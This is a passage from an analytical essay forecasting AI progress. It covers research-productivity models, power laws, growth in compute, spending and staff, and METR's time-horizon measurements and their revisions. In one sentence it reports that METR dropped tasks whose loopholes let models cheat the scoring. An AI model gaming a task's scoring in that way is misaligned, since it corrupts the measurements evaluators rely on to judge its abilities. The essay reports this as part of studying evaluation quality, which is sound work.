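Here A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, L is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. Better tools and earlier discoveries make progress easier, which raises φ, but researchers also tend to solve the easy problems first, which lowers it. Dividing both sides by A shows that when φ is below 1, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain as technology advances. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

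With φ below 1, constant effort gives slower than exponential growth. If L doesn't change, the solution is

A^(1−φ) = A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·θ·L^λ·t,

where A₀ is the starting level, so A eventually grows as a power of time. Take φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and an initial growth rate of 10% a year. The first doubling takes about 8 years, the next about 12 and the one after that about 17.

Now let L grow exponentially at rate n. For A to grow at a constant rate, L^λ·A^(φ−1) has to stay constant, so the growth of L^λ, which is λn, must balance (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. This gives

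growth rate of A = λn/(1−φ).

In the example, effort that grows by 10% a year eventually produces technology that grows by 20% a year and doubles about every three and a half years. If A grows faster than the formula allows, difficulty rises faster than effort, and progress slows until A's growth returns to the predicted rate. The reverse happens if A grows more slowly. In the long run, A is therefore proportional to L raised to the power λ/(1−φ), which is the power law that Eth needs.

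In these models, technology can grow exponentially even if ideas get harder to find, because rising research effort makes up for the rising difficulty. φ no longer has to equal exactly 1, since any value below 1 will do, but effort now has to grow exponentially. Open Philanthropy's report put a probability of about 75% on models of this type as the explanation for the steady economic growth of recent times. These models predict that growth will slow during this century, because the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth slows. The report considers both stagnation and AI-driven growth of more than 30% a year plausible.

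Eth and Davidson (2025) defended a closely related power law for AI software in an appendix to *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In their version, software capacity doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. If λ = 1, this power law follows from the research equation, because A^(1−φ) then rises in proportion to cumulative effort, and r equals 1/(1−φ) once the starting level is negligible.

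Eth and Davidson argue that people discover the easier ideas first, so a steady stream of ideas requires growing effort, and that each idea improves software by some percentage, so a steady stream of ideas gives exponential growth. Effort and capacity need not grow at the same rate, so r can differ from 1. As evidence, they cite experience curves and the long period in which research effort and income per person both grew exponentially, with income growing more slowly. They also cite AI itself, where the computing power needed to run an image recognition system of a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, while the number of AI researchers and their funding grew roughly exponentially. Most of this evidence is a comparison of two rising trends. Eth and Davidson call most of their reasoning and evidence "either speculative or indirect" and accept that the pattern could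 be an artefact, though they find the power law much more plausible than the main alternatives.

### How much harder ideas get

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known measurements of research productivity, which it defines as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If ideas did not get harder to find, this ratio would stay constant. In chips, it fell by about 6.8% a year. Moore's law held for decades only because the industry kept adding researchers, and by the time of the study each doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort grew 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the companies sampled.

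They summarise each field by β, which is 1 − φ if λ = 1. Technology's growth rate is then the growth rate of research effort divided by β. The table shows what their estimates would imply if research effort grew by 10% a year in every field. Corn and cotton each have two estimates, and the table uses the higher one.

| Output | β | Implied growth per year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
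| Chip density | 0.2 | 50% | 1.4 years |
| Sales of listed companies | 1.1 | 9% | 8 years |
| Cotton yields | 2.5 | 4% | 17 years |
| Productivity of the whole economy | 3.4 | 3% | 24 years |
| Corn yields | 7.2 | 1.4% | 50 years |

The research equation therefore allows exponential growth in all five, with doubling times from about a year to half a century. Chips also had one of the steeper falls in research productivity, but Bloom and colleagues show that this is because research on chips grew so fast. Each percentage gain in density made the next only slightly harder. Cotton may be an exception, because the lower of its two estimates is −0.9, which would mean that ideas got easier to find and that the formula for steady growth doesn't apply.

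Whether ideas are getting "harder to find" depends on how they are counted. Bloom and colleagues count ideas so that each one brings the same percentage gain, and they say a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A comment in the *Must-Read* series of Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, calls it odd to take exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense, and the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined. It would be strange if that doubling took no more people than the first. The comment adds that being easy to write down doesn't make exponential models the right default.

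The blogger Scott Alexander, whom The Roots of Progress quotes, had a similar complaint but drew a conclusion closer to Eth's. If American economic growth had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be 50% a year and the average income would be $50 million. Alexander therefore proposes constant progress in response to exponentially growing inputs as the null hypothesis. This is the same as Eth's default if "constant progress" means a constant percentage, but it is linear growth if it means a constant amount.

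A more serious problem, which also weakens the factory data, is that when two series rise together closely, it is hard to estimate λ and φ separately. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, re-examined Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy and found a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and research effort. They calculated that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from φ. They couldn't rule out λ = 0, at which research effort has no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). These data therefore provide little evidence that research drives growth, though there may be other good reasons to believe it.

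Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, a chess program. They measured its efficiency from 2013 to 2024 by how much less computation it needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of test games its developers ran. Because the two didn't rise in step, they could estimate λ and φ separately with reasonable precision. Stockfish is a single program, and its efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Even so, a case like this is more informative about the research equation than another pair of smooth trends would be.

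Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, also challenge the explanation. They tracked the patents of American companies over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research spending has risen, while the growth of companies after accounting for their patents has fallen. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, researchers haven't run short of ideas, and the slowdown comes at some later stage. But Erdil and colleagues point out that patents are an imperfect measure, because changes in the law can alter how many inventions companies patent. The result also matters less for Eth's argument than for the phrase "ideas get harder to find", because a power law from effort to growth can hold whichever stage causes the diminishing returns. Still, a forecaster who misidentifies the cause has less reason to expect the power law to carry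 over to AI.

### Adding or multiplying improvements

If output rises with the logarithm of its inputs instead of a power of them, exponential growth in inputs produces only linear growth in output. If y = b·ln x and x = x₀·e^(gt), then y = b·ln x₀ + b·g·t. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that science works this way, because the number of first-rate discoveries rose steadily while resources grew exponentially. Similarly, the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly constant while research spending has grown exponentially.

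Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave a general reason to expect logarithmic returns. Suppose a field has many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with how useful their solutions are. For instance, ten problems might take about a day each, ten about 10 days each and ten about 100 days each. Researchers who start with the easiest need about 10 days for the first ten solutions, 100 days for the next ten and 1,000 for the ten after that. Each tenfold increase in effort brings another ten solutions and about the same additional benefit.

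Eth and Davidson cite this result in support of their power law, and the two can be consistent. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt shows that logarithmic returns produce an experience curve, which is a power law, if each breakthrough multiplies the existing efficiency. Two discoveries that would each halve a cost then cut it to a quarter together. If each tenfold increase in research brings ten improvements, and each improvement raises efficiency by 7%, then efficiency doubles whenever research grows tenfold, because 1.07 to the tenth power is about 2. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. If each improvement added a fixed amount instead, efficiency would rise only with the logarithm of research.

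Savings in computation mostly multiply, whereas the number of approved drugs grows by addition, since a new drug for asthma doesn't double the number of drugs for diabetes. If one technique halves the computation needed for training and another halves what remains, a developer who uses both needs a quarter as much. That savings multiply in this way supports a power law for the efficiency of AI software.

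The case for exponential growth in capability is less clear, because it depends on the scale. Capability grows logarithmically with effective compute when measured with the ECI, but as a power law when measured in hours. We can't use the theory of research to choose between the two scales.

A researcher applying the research equation to a measure X may be unsure whether A should stand for X, its logarithm or its exponential. Erdil and colleagues recommend the version that would eventually grow exponentially if inputs did. A researcher who follows this advice has assumed that exponential inputs lead to exponential outputs, and so can't use the equation to prove it.

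### How far the default reaches

A power law fitted on one range may fail outside it. Whitfill and colleagues tested models that Meta and Alibaba released in 2024. Developers have since trained models with considerably more compute, so forecasts from the fitted line already extend past the range of the data. The slight levelling at the top of that range could be a quirk of how Meta trained its models or the start of a bend. If the exponent a fell from 1 to 0.5, growth would still look exponential afterwards, but the doubling time would be twice as long.

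Cotton-Barratt expects logarithmic returns to fail early in a field's life, when returns may be better than logarithmic, and late, when they may be worse because researchers run out of problems. The derivation also assumes that no single discovery is much larger than the next biggest. Neural networks broke that assumption in computer chess when Stockfish adopted them, and a new training method could break it in AI. The Roots of Progress accepts that individual technologies tend to follow S-curves, but expects exponential growth for the economy as a whole because new technologies take over when old ones level off. For AI, exponential growth is therefore a better default for a broad measure, such as general software work, than for a single method or benchmark.

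Another weakness is that the examples come mostly from technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find suitable data, but they required at least ten years of unbroken figures on cost and production. An invention that never sold, or that stopped improving and vanished after five years, left no such record. Bloom and colleagues also dropped many possible cases because they could not match a technology's progress to the research behind it. The steel commenter on LessWrong comes close to admitting the same bias, writing that a branch of technology that doesn't find a few compounding improvements "probably won't go anywhere". Nobody would then cite it as an example of exponential growth.

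Selection of this kind matters less for a technology that has already improved for years. For AI at software tasks, the relevant comparison is with technologies that had also been improving for several years, rather than with every technology anyone ever tried. Many technologies with that record went on to improve exponentially for decades, but databases that leave out short-lived technologies make it harder to learn how often they stopped.

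The argument depends on the condition in the title of Noosphere89's post, "assuming it increases at all". In the power law, this means that a must be greater than zero. If a is zero, extra input doesn't change the output, however fast the input grows. AI software work clearly meets the condition. Noosphere89 extends the argument to messier tasks, expecting them to follow the same curve from a lower starting point, but that requires evidence that AI is getting better at them. If every system so far has failed completely at a kind of task, Eth's argument gives no value for a, and therefore no doubling time.

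## Why inputs have grown exponentially, and what happens if they slow

Eth's argument requires the inputs to AI, mainly computing power (compute), money and researchers, to grow at a constant rate. All three have grown very fast in recent years, but only training compute has a long record of steady growth.

### How fast the inputs are growing

The table's figures for training compute, chips sold each quarter and chip performance per dollar come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard with data up to November. Epoch AI is also the source for total chip capacity and for the spending row, which covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle and comes from *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. The two staff estimates come from earlier studies, via Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

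| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a leading language model | 5× | 5 months | since 2020 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.3× to 2.4× | 10 months | since late 2022 |
| Capital spending of five large technology companies | 1.7× | 16 months | since March 2023 |
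| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | since 2023 |

The evidence for exponential growth is by far the strongest for training compute. It has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or about 13 doublings, and Epoch AI finds a similar rate of 4.4× a year for AI models since 2010. The other trends are short. Chip performance per dollar has had time for only about two doublings, which is too few to show that growth is exponential. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

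Growth in chip sales has already slowed. The capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Total capacity is roughly the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing at this rate, growth in the total will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

The figures for staff growth are the least certain. Tadepalli estimates that staff grow 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and 2.4-fold at AI companies generally, while Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold for OpenAI. Research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year, so the leading companies can't keep doubling their staff for long by hiring from it. Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of research labour as AI systems do more of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the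 prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month.

### Why training compute has grown so steadily

Developers get more training compute by spending more and by buying chips that perform better per dollar. The cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold growth in compute, close to the observed rate. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending for the rest.

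Eth thinks that a power law also explains the falling price of computing. Eth attributes the extra money to the excitement that better AI creates, which attracts investors and researchers, who make AI better still. Anthropic is an extreme case. By May 2026, its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times the roughly $9 billion of late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

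Eth concedes that this explanation is vaguer than the one for chips, because hype could also produce growth that isn't exponential. Eth's only defence of the exponential is that investment and staff do seem to have grown roughly that way. Total spending has been much less regular. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest data-centre builders rising by 35% in 2021 and 21% in 2022, falling by 3% in 2023, then rising by 56%, 73% and 87% in the next three years.

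Eth also mentions that developers plan each large training run as a multiple of the last. This makes sense under a power law, because users could hardly tell a model trained with 10% more compute from its predecessor. But this practice sets only how much larger each run is, and the growth rate also depends on how often the runs happen. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold larger run is possible every 17 months. If the data centres for the next run took three years to build, growth would fall to about 2.2-fold a year, even though each run was still ten times larger than the last.

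Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this argument about a company's total stock of compute. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning and operation. At OpenAI's rate of growth, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Individual training runs could keep growing faster than the stock for a while if the company devotes a larger share of its chips to them.

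Training compute has probably grown more steadily than spending because developers have had room to lengthen training runs and take a larger share of the world's AI chips. The length of a training run has grown by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. If they then add no extra chips to compensate, growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers' share of the world's AI chips also has a limit, since it can't rise above 100%.

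### A model in which everything depends on compute

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a compute slowdown would do to the time horizon. In their model, the horizon H is a power law of effective compute, A·C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms:

H = B·(A·C)^γ.

Algorithms improve according to the economists' research equation, with compute for experiments, E, in place of researchers:

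dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^φ.

If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at r times that rate, where r = λ/(1 − φ). Because compute is growing so fast, Whitfill and colleagues expect most of this adjustment to take only months. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of H = γ·(1 + r)·g.

Compute therefore contributes both through larger training runs and through the experiments that improve the algorithms. Halving g halves the horizon's growth rate and so doubles its doubling time, whatever the values of γ and r.

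The boldest assumption is that research needs only compute. This rules out AI systems doing so much research that algorithms improve ever faster on the same chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until something like that begins. In an appendix, they let research depend on staff as well, with about two thirds of the weight on staff. In that version, if compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the growth rate of the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. With the 2.3-fold staff growth that Tadepalli uses and fivefold compute growth, the same formula gives a fall of about 40%. Adding staff makes only a modest difference because most of the horizon's growth still comes from compute.

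The evidence for the power law itself is the experiment on Llama and Qwen models, which gave an estimate of about 0.45 for the exponent γ. With that exponent, doubling effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.37.

### The seven-year delay

To forecast the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues first projected compute. They estimated OpenAI's past spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added the company's own projections up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. In this projection, compute roughly follows its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

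A one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success it arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation would suggest. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter at any given date and so has more doublings left when the slowdown begins. If n doublings remain, the old doubling time is T, and growth falls to a fraction q of its old rate, then

delay = n·T·(1/q − 1).

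If the doubling time is seven months and the growth rate halves, each remaining doubling adds seven months of delay. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 2.45 doublings below its 50% horizon, so the slowdown would delay the same milestone by about 17 months more at 80% than at 50%. A slowdown also delays a one-year horizon more than a one-week horizon, because the one-year horizon is more doublings away.

When Whitfill and colleagues included the slight levelling of the Llama and Qwen results in the forecast, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven. They describe the whole scenario as mainly illustrative because it depends on one company's plans.

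Progress since then has been faster than the forecast assumed. The forecast started from a doubling time of seven months, and METR's current figure is about 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 5.1 doublings longer. Those doublings would take until late 2028 at seven months each, but only until mid-2027 at 3.6 months. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as wide as it was for GPT-5, the faster pace would bring a one-month horizon at 80% in early 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. Most of the seven-year delay would then disappear, though longer horizons would still be late.

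The faster pace is also a problem for the model. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 would have required compute growth to rise from 5-fold to about 23-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures show no such increase, although they include few recent models from companies that keep their training compute secret. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Something other than the amount of compute must have sped up horizon growth. A likely cause is the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced such models in September 2024, while models without this training have gained 6 points a year.

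### How much comes from algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues' own data also allow a division of the credit between compute and algorithms. Dividing the growth rate of the horizon by γ gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves the part due to algorithms. They get 1.27 per year, which means that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Tadepalli combined this with training compute that grew 4.5-fold a year:

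share from algorithms = 1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46.

The confidence interval runs from 31% to 71%. Two other methods give similar estimates. In Ho and colleagues' capability scores, software accounts for 0.30 units of yearly progress and compute for 0.27, a software share of 52%. An older estimate, based on how quickly language models' training compute requirements fell, gives a share of 40%.

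The share due to algorithms depends on the doubling time and the rate of compute growth. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and fivefold compute growth a year, the same calculation raises the share to 68% and implies that algorithms improve 32-fold a year. That rate is so high that γ, which comes from models released in 2024, may be too low for current training methods.

The 46% is algorithms' share of past horizon growth, and Whitfill and colleagues could accept it without changing their forecast. The important dispute is whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute growth slowed. If they did, halving compute growth would affect only the 54% of horizon growth that comes directly from compute. Horizon growth would then fall by 27%, and the doubling time would lengthen by a factor of 1/0.73, or 1.37. A seven-month doubling time would become 9.6 months, compared with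 14 months if algorithmic progress slowed along with compute growth.

The table repeats the calculation for the old and current doubling times. In the "flat spending" row, annual spending on new chips stays constant, so compute eventually grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar. All doubling times are in months.

| Compute growth per year | From 7, algorithms slow too | From 7, algorithms keep pace | From 3.6, algorithms slow too | From 3.6, algorithms keep pace |
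|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (unchanged) | 7 | 7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2.2× (half the rate) | 14 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.5× (flat spending) | 28 | 12 | 14.5 | 6.1 |
| None | no steady doubling | 15 | no steady doubling | 7.8 |

The evidence doesn't settle which column is right. Tadepalli's model of AI research includes only human researchers and the AI systems that work alongside them. It leaves out compute for experiments, though Tadepalli acknowledges that experiments could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu estimated that researchers can replace compute quite easily if the measure includes all research compute, but not at all if it includes only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

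A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Tadepalli also uses, supports the slower columns. They retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. If compute stops growing, the benefit of each such innovation stops growing too, even if researchers keep finding new ones at the same rate. The recent acceleration is the best evidence for the faster columns, because the horizon began growing faster without a matching rise in compute. But if reasoning models were a single large discovery, another may not arrive when compute growth slows.

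### Whether spending can keep outgrowing the economy

AI spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, because it would eventually exceed the economy's total output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would equal all of today's world output by about 2034. If it grew 70% a year instead, it would reach that level by about 2036. Growth would have to slow well before either date, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

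The leading developers have some room to grow before then. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five, around 2031. After that they can grow only as fast as the total, and for them to keep quadrupling, capital spending would have to more than double each year. Epoch AI therefore expects that within a few years the leading developers will slow down, dominate the industry, or both. It does not expect progress to stop in 2029, because even flat spending would keep adding chips, and the chips keep improving.

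Spending has shown little sign of slowing so far in 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies' plans for the full year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. At the start of the year, Epoch AI projected $770 billion for 2026, including Oracle, by extending the 70% trend, while company statements and analysts pointed to less. Vanguard's figure for 2026 is $777 billion, so extending the trend gave a more accurate forecast than the analysts did.

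However, the money now comes from different places. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which spending grows by 70% a year and the companies' operating cash flow by 23%, so spending overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. Fitzgerald's four companies had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the preceding twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

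Borrowing can fill the gap for a while. Investors have lent nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the equipment, promised to cover part of the losses if payments stop. Lenders also put up $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute. But these loans depend on future revenue, so a year of disappointing revenue could cut off the money much faster than the limit set by world output would.

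Forecasters disagree about when the slowdown will start. In Vanguard's chart, the analysts' consensus is that spending will rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay near that level until 2030, as in the "flat spending" row of the table. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend 60% more in 2027 than in 2026, up from its earlier forecast of 50%. Because chips are also getting cheaper, 60% more money buys about 2.4 times as much new compute, which is close to the "half the rate" row. The leading developers can stay above both rows as long as they keep taking a larger share of the world's chips.

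## How well an exponential fits the record on software tasks

If steadily growing inputs lead to exponential growth in capability, the time horizon should follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR's record on software tasks is the longest series for checking this. It begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. METR published major revisions in January and November 2026. The points fall fairly close to a line, but the recent part is steeper. The original doubling time was about seven months, and the current one is about 3.6 months.

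### The first version of the series

The 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues used in 2025 came from three collections. One has 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote to measure models from before 2023. Another has 97 tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last has seven research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. People spent 2,529 hours on the timed attempts. They nearly always succeeded at the single steps, but only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks.

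Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models, with about eight attempts per task, and fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons. A later revision of the paper includes OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The fitted doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The interval comes from refitting the line to each of 10,000 random samples of task groups, tasks and attempts, drawn with repeats allowed. It shows how much the answer might change with another selection of similar tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the human times, and it assumes that a straight line is the right shape.

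Two results already suggested a faster pace. o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, but this is not fully independent confirmation of the trend. METR explained in a January 2026 note that the 80% and 50% horizons are linked, because a logistic curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at long tasks that it usually fails, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even if it is no worse at short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that giving all models the same slope predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must have the same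 doubling time.

### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Most of the removed and updated tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model cheat. The number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched testing software and estimated new horizons for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend.

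The table shows the doubling times that METR calculated before and after the revision, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them for both versions.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is less reassuring than it looks because both lines start from the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

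The later doubling times fell because the revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version went from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. The original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 came out 32 months apart. Between them, the horizon doubled 5.7 times by the old estimates, or once every 5.6 months, and 6.5 times by the new ones, or once every five months. The models and their release dates were the same, so this difference came entirely from how METR tested them.

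METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The new software mattered less. For example, Opus 4.5's horizon on the old tasks was 270 minutes with the new software and 289 with the old. METR thinks the new collection probably has a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different underlying trend, which it calls a natural result of updating the collection without rigid rules for choosing tasks. The revised doubling time since 2023 is inside the old confidence interval, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two collections share most of theirs.

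In March, METR made a smaller revision to correct a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters of a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models, so it also made the trend slightly less steep. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. The 89-day trend covers nearly eight doublings between the start of 2024 and November 2025, so losing a third of one would lengthen the doubling time to about 92 days.

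### Longer tasks in November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours. Opus 4.5 had come out two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours, which would mean a doubling time of two months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to nearly four doublings.

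METR's old time horizon chart ended in May with Claude Mythos. Kinniment and colleagues published its replacement on 20 November, describing AI capabilities in their title as "harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models did less well on tasks that require judgement.

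Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months from this update, or about 110 days. That is between January's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so not every revision has made progress look faster. It is still about half the original doubling time. A five-hour horizon would reach 16 hours after a year if it doubled every seven months, and 50 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

### Errors in the human times

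As before, few people have been timed doing the longest of the new tasks. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even if it comes from a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in the human times, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider.

ErnestScribbler also accounted for failed attempts. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, it would have taken them more than six hours, but METR's average includes only the people who finished. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error that shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 also changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

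A systematic error of this kind multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it does not change the slope of the trend line. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at the current pace shifts the date of any milestone by about four months.

An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. A simple version is

measured time = c · (true time)^b,

where b and c are constants. If the true doubling time is T, the measured one is T/b, because raising a quantity to a power divides its doubling time by that power. METR's data would contain an error of this kind if its stronger experts received the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose that the measured times are right at one minute but half as long as they should be at 16 hours. There are 9.9 doublings between one minute and 16 hours, and the measured times would cover only 8.9 of them, so b is 0.9. A measured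 doubling time of 3.6 months would then correspond to a true one of 3.2 months, which means that progress would be faster than it appears.

Estimated task times could produce the opposite error, making growth look faster than it is. METR estimated the human times for 26 of the 31 long tasks in its January collection. If such estimates are right at one minute but twice too long at 16 hours, b is 1.1, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a true doubling time of four months. The effect on the recent trend is larger if all of the error lies in the last few doublings.

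When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The gap may come partly from the human times for SWE-bench, which are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. These estimates may be too short for newcomers, especially on the easier bugs, which would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard bugs and make progress look faster. To explain the whole gap, each doubling of a newcomer's time would have to appear as about two doublings in the estimates. That is a large distortion, and there may be other causes as well.

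### Comparing the curves

Even with perfect human times, the points might follow something other than an exponential. In the original paper, METR compared the exponential with a linear trend and a hyperbolic one. A hyperbola has the form

h = K / (t* − t),

where t* is the date at which the horizon h becomes infinite and K is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. According to METR, the exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either alternative.

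In a rough calculation, linear and hyperbolic curves do much worse than an exponential. A straight line through GPT-2's 2 seconds in February 2019 and o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives a horizon of 73 minutes in March 2023, when the original GPT-4 was released. An exponential through the same two points gives about 7 minutes, and a hyperbola gives 6 seconds. METR's estimate for GPT-4 at the time was 5.4 minutes. The hyperbola also becomes infinite less than a day after o3's release.

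This is good evidence against linear growth, but it rules out only very strong acceleration. Raising the bottom of the formula to a power gives a whole family of superexponential curves,

h = K / (t* − t)^n,

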